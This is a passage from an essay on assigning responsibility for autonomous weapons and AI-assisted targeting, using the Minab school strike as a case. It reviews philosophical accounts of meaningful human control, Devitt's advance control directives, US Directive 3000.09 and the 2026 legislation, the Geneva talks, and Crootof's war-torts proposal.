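Investigators of the Minab strike have to work out whose job it was to notice the school. Philosophers, officials and legislators have proposed ways to assign such duties in advance, including who must understand a system, who may launch it and who is liable if it kills the wrong people. Many proposals aim at meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough influence over a weapon to be responsible for what it does. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into diplomacy in 2013. Many governments took it up, perhaps partly because it leaves open how much control is enough.

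### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over systems made up of machines and people. They adapted these from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that people control their behaviour if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

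Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to test this is to change a fact and see whether the system's behaviour changes too. If the soldiers in the column put up their hands, the commander has a decisive reason not to bomb them, but the drone bombs them anyway, so it fails. Adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends wouldn't help, because the raised hands still wouldn't change the outcome. A missile-defence system over an empty sea might pass even if nobody approves each shot, as long as it fires only at missiles. The targeting process behind the Minab strike failed, although people approved the strike, because the target list didn't change when the building became a school.

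The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to avoid a crash, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink. Likewise, a commander who cannot reach a drone days after launching it may still have to answer for the launch.

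The condition is met only if one person understands both how the system fails and that they could be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose a drone's engineers know exactly when it misreads a surrender but never imagine that anyone could hold them responsible for a death, while the commander expects to answer for any deaths but has no idea how the software fails. The condition isn't met, even though together they know everything they need to. This suggests teaching the commander how the software fails or giving one of the engineers a formal share in the decision to launch.

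The conditions are less helpful about how fully a weapon must meet them. No drone will recognise every surrender, and the conditions don't specify how many it may miss. They also depend on which reasons count as moral. A drone that kills prisoners on the orders of a murderous commander does exactly what he wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can say that his wishes aren't moral reasons, but then people who disagree about whether a strike is right may also disagree about whether anyone controls the weapon.

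### What the human is there to do

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini identify three functions that a human serves in an attack. As a fail-safe actor, the human stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an accountability attractor, the human makes it possible to hold someone legally responsible if the attack breaks the law. As a moral agency enactor, the human ensures that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect other people's lives.

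"Accountability attractor" is an unfortunate name, since a moral crumple zone attracts accountability too. The Patriot operators of 2003 had about a minute to decide and hardly any independent information. They were poor fail-safes, and it is doubtful that they made much of a moral decision, but an investigator could easily have identified them. Making someone an accountability attractor seems fair only when that person can also act as a fail-safe or make moral decisions.

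Acting as a fail-safe and making the moral decision may also call for different people. A person acting as a fail-safe has to be quick and close to the controls, while a person making a moral decision needs time and the authority to call off the attack. An operator might do the first job and a commander the second. Each could then be held responsible for their own job, but not for the whole attack.

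Amoroso and Tamburrini vary the amount of human control they ask for by situation. Their scale runs from a person choosing each target, through a person approving or vetoing the machine's choices, to no human involvement. They require close human control by default and allow less only in exceptional cases on which states have agreed, such as defences that shoot down incoming missiles.

### Orders written in advance

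Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes three situations in which nobody can act as a fail-safe during an attack. One person may have too many machines to follow, the machines may act too fast, or they may act so slowly that people stop paying attention, as with an underwater vehicle that spends weeks crossing an ocean.

Her solution comes from medicine. Since the 1970s patients have written advance care directives, which specify the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt proposes that commanders write advance control directives for machines that will be out of reach. A commander would go through roughly these steps:

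1. Staff gather what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather.
2. They build a simulated battlefield in which they can vary what the machine's sensors and radio links report.
3. The commander works through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They slow down a fast system and speed up a slow one until people can follow each decision.
4. The team considers other ways to achieve the aim, then decides what the machine may do, what will trigger it and in what order.
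5. They write the orders, run them in simulation, and correct them until the machine does what the commander meant.
6. The commander signs. Devitt suggests that higher commanders should also have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.
7. The machine records what it does and delivers the record when contact resumes, so that staff can improve the next directive.

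The directive would describe the machine's weaknesses, the missions and conditions it is intended for, the legal limits, and the risks the commander is willing to take. It would also distinguish functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised, so that investigators would know whom to ask about each.

In the case of the surrendering column, somebody on the team would probably have suggested simulating a surrender. If the simulated drone had dropped its bombs, the directive could have kept the real one away from units that were cut off or retreating. One or two tests would not be enough, because a drone that misreads one surrender in ten still has about a 4 percent chance of passing 30 simulated surrenders in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The team would need about 300 tests without a failure to show with similar confidence that the drone misreads fewer than one in a hundred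 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and that assumes real surrenders look like the simulated ones.

Devitt's directive requires more of the commander than Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check", in which an officer accepts responsibility for whatever a weapon does. A patient's directive carries less weight if doctors gave the patient poor information. Similarly, Devitt thinks a commander is not morally responsible if others provided only partial information to suit their own agenda, because the commander did not decide freely enough.

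Devitt admits that her model has a serious weakness. There is a good deal of evidence that advance care directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter to patients, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to anticipate the changes. War is similarly hard to predict. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what was agreed in advance.

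That reliability can also do harm. A drone that never departs from Monday's directive will still be following it on Thursday, after the enemy has collapsed and begun to surrender. So a directive should probably state when it expires and which battlefield changes cancel it, and the drone should return if it cannot get the directive renewed. A commander who signs a directive with no end date bears more responsibility than one who signs a directive that lasts six hours.

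### Whom the American rules name

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but this requirement has lacked a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It also requires commanders and operators who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

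Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The directive's 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through this process, but Breaking Defense reported that it set no major new limits on developing the weapons.

The directive is about weapons, so it is unclear how far it applies to software like Maven that recommends targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. An amendment to the House of Representatives' draft defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon update its policy on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including the development of targets, according to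 Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and required it to review the directive every year. No new version seems to have become public by early December.

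The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders and heads of agencies answerable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, and for not using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. The section doesn't mention people killed by mistake. Other parts of the memorandum say that AI can help to minimise harm to civilians and must operate within the law, and commanders' existing duties still apply. But it is odd that a document about AI in war spells out accountability for spying on Americans and leaves accountability for killing foreigners to other rules.

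It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's approval. Suppliers therefore have less power over a system after the sale, and less responsibility for what happens with it. Officials who insist on control over these changes have less excuse if they keep using a system after its maker has warned them about it.

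According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That makes it easy to find a responsible officer, but those who would hold the officer to account belong to the same institution. Walzer had the same worry when he considered a civilian review board.

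### The Senate's text

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with more detailed rules. Systems would have to let "commanders and operators" exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Liang reports that people would have to be able to supervise and stop the systems, which would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. If it had collected such reports in 2003, the Patriot crew in the second shootdown might have heard more about the first. Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the text would get through Congress.

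Most of it follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill names officials more precisely than the committee's phrase about commanders and operators. The under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify each weapon before development and again, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, before fielding. The second check would also cover the screens and the training. The director of operational testing would have to make sure the weapon works in realistic conditions and that trained operators can readily understand its interface and switch its functions off.

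The bill sorts weapons by the "appropriate level of human judgment", but its two levels describe only how much danger a weapon poses if it fails, not what anyone has to do about it. For other AI capabilities, the higher level covers systems that use certain private data and systems whose failure would severely affect their mission. A targeting program that misidentifies a school as a barracks might not clearly fit either description, since the strike could be carried out exactly as planned.

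Each verification would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". Software can change a great deal in that time, and the bill requires further tests when it does, but the under secretary's verification could still cover a drone whose current software that office has never seen.

There is also an exception for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defense secretary could use such a weapon after finding it safer and more reliable than the monitored alternatives and notifying Congress, unless a defense committee objected within 30 days. This at least makes a senior politician decide, and the committees could not easily claim later that they had not been consulted.

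### Whether the named person gains any control

A rule that names someone as responsible for a weapon can give that person control over it, or it can just give the public someone to blame. We can find out which by asking what the person could have done to prevent a particular harm, and whether the rule helped them do it.

The under secretary's power matches the role's responsibility fairly well. An official who can refuse to field a drone can also insist that someone first test how it responds to people with their hands up. No one at a lower level can require this for every drone of that type. The under secretary therefore has control over a type of weapon, though not over any one patrol. Under the Coons-Reed bill, the weapon's design must also let operators notice unintended behaviour and stop it. This duty on the engineers gives operators some power.

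The bill's requirement that personnel "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons is more worrying. If one operator has to watch twenty drones, the requirement gives her a duty she doesn't have the means to carry out, and someone could accuse her of inattention after an accident.

The same thing can happen to a senior official. The director of operational testing would have to ensure that all these weapons work, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If testing shrinks in proportion to the budget, an office that could test 30 systems a year could test only ten. The director should say publicly which systems nobody has tested. If one of them kills the wrong people, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever cut the budget and fielded the system anyway.

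An approver's record of refusals can also help show whether the approval is a real check. If an official has signed 200 verifications and refused none, the weapons may all have been sound, or the official's review may add nothing. The Pentagon could test this by occasionally submitting a design with a known flaw, just as it could include wrong recommendations in an operator's training.

When someone who has no control is named as responsible, relatives at least know whom to ask. But a rule that mentions only "ultimate human responsibility" still allows an army to punish that person for the outcome.

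### A new command

Nobody has had the job of preparing the whole American military to use autonomous weapons, but a planned headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, could take it on. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the command on 30 September. According to an internal memo of 30 November, described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon aims to send the president a choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon needs authorisation from Congress to create a full combatant command, though Hegseth could delegate some existing powers without it, according to the memo.

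The Senate committee's draft proposes a similar command. According to Liang, it would train forces and write doctrine, while other commands would use the weapons in operations. This could help because one four-star officer would be answerable for whether operators everywhere learn how their systems fail, which no single field commander can ensure. The Pentagon's plan also includes career fields for robotics, which might produce officers with the expertise that Huntington's account of a profession requires.

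A field commander who misuses a drone could blame the new command for training the operators badly, and the new command could reply that it didn't choose the target. The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is mostly about building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly, and it doesn't mention testing or civilians. If the Pentagon wants the new commander to be responsible when these weapons fail, it should write that into the job before anyone takes it.

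### What governments have agreed in Geneva

International rules are much less specific. In 2019, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions about weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that autonomous weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command.

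The first of these principles excludes one bad answer to the question of who is responsible, but it doesn't establish which of the good answers is right. An army could comply by holding the general responsible or by blaming the lieutenant for everything. The principles are also not legally binding.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that month, in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

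Even a nonbinding text could help if it asked each state to name which office approves an autonomous weapon, which sets limits on its use, and which investigates when it kills the wrong people. Governments might accept this more easily than a ban, because each could keep its own chain of command.

### Gaps as an institution's choice

Lukas Filler attributes gaps in accountability to "institutional choice" rather than technology, and argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that armies have no excuse for leaving these things unsettled. He reasons that weapons have never had intentions, so it changes nothing that software has none, and the person who authorises its use remains responsible. He adds that human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, and that a machine's logs may make this easier.

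Filler warns against confusing such a record with accountability. A log can show that the software gave a building a score of 94, but it can't determine who should have questioned the score. He therefore asks for three things:

- Commanders must be able to explain when a system is reliable and when it isn't, or they have not earned the authority to delegate to it.
- Armies should build in what he calls "structural friction", such as testing, legal review and limits on use, before anyone launches the system.
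- Nobody should deploy a system until the army can show who is accountable for each shortcut and each accepted risk.

He has less faith in a human's ability to interrupt an attack, because many attacks will be too fast. The Senate committee insists on ways to intervene. Which view is right probably depends on the weapon. When a missile defence has only seconds to fire, a person can do little, so almost all the control has to come earlier. A drone that patrols for three days leaves plenty of time for a recall, and a commander who relied only on limits set before the launch would be giving up control for no good reason.

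If everyone was careful and the drone still killed its prisoners, Filler could say that the army chose to accept a small risk of this, and that whoever accepted it can explain why. This makes them answerable but not blameworthy, because accepting a small risk for a good reason is not wrong.

The word "institutional" can also obscure which people are responsible. If a general says that the air force chose to skip the surrender tests, we still don't know who skipped them. Filler seems to see this, since he wants identifiable people attached to each risk.

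He also points out that a commander who refuses to use AI may be culpable. If a commander chose a less discriminating method because it felt morally safer, and it killed a family that a well-tested system would have spared, those deaths were avoidable.

### Paying without finding anyone guilty

Under Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", a state would have to pay for a serious violation of the law of war whether or not any individual was guilty. She argued in 2016 that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case no one would be criminally liable. She compared this to the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many people and courts developed modern tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation.

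In principle, Additional Protocol I already makes a state liable to compensate for violations "if the case demands", and responsible for the acts of "persons forming part of its armed forces". A drone is not a person, but a state would have trouble using that to deny responsibility for its own weapon. The larger obstacle to compensation is that victims rarely have a court where they can sue a foreign army.

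Crootof's 2016 version also leaves room to dispute whether there was a violation, because a reasonable mistake often isn't one. In 2022 she proposed a broader scheme in which states would pay for harm to civilians in war even if the attack was lawful. That would cover the families in the warehouse however carefully the lieutenant looked, but not the surrendering column, because the dead were soldiers.

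If a state had to pay for harm whether or not it was careless, victims' families could receive money before investigators had decided whether the engineer or the commander was responsible. This is the rule's main advantage. The state would also have less reason to conceal carelessness, and large enough payments would give it a reason to buy safer weapons.

At current rates, payments for people killed would be too small, because an army could treat them as a routine cost of operations. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, the United States paid about $6,000 in condolence for each person killed, without accepting legal liability. At that rate, payments for all 156 people on the Minab prosecutor's list would total $936,000, less than the price of one cruise missile.

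Larger payments would still come from the treasury, so the official who skipped a test might never notice them. A defence ministry could charge them to the office that bought the weapon or the command that used it. That might make the office or command more careful, or it might lead them to avoid a weapon that is safer than the alternatives.

Compensation also doesn't condemn anyone who deserves condemnation. If a commander launched the drone knowing that it attacked people who surrendered, paying the families would not substitute for a trial, and Crootof intends war torts to supplement criminal law. Money doesn't correct the database or the software that caused the deaths either, and a state that pays everyone may feel less pressure to find out what went wrong.

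A state may deny that a weapon was its own, since it owes no compensation if someone else did the killing. A compensation scheme would therefore need investigators who can demand the weapon's records. It could also require the state to send the victims' families the money, a written account of what happened, and the name of the office that approved the weapon's use.
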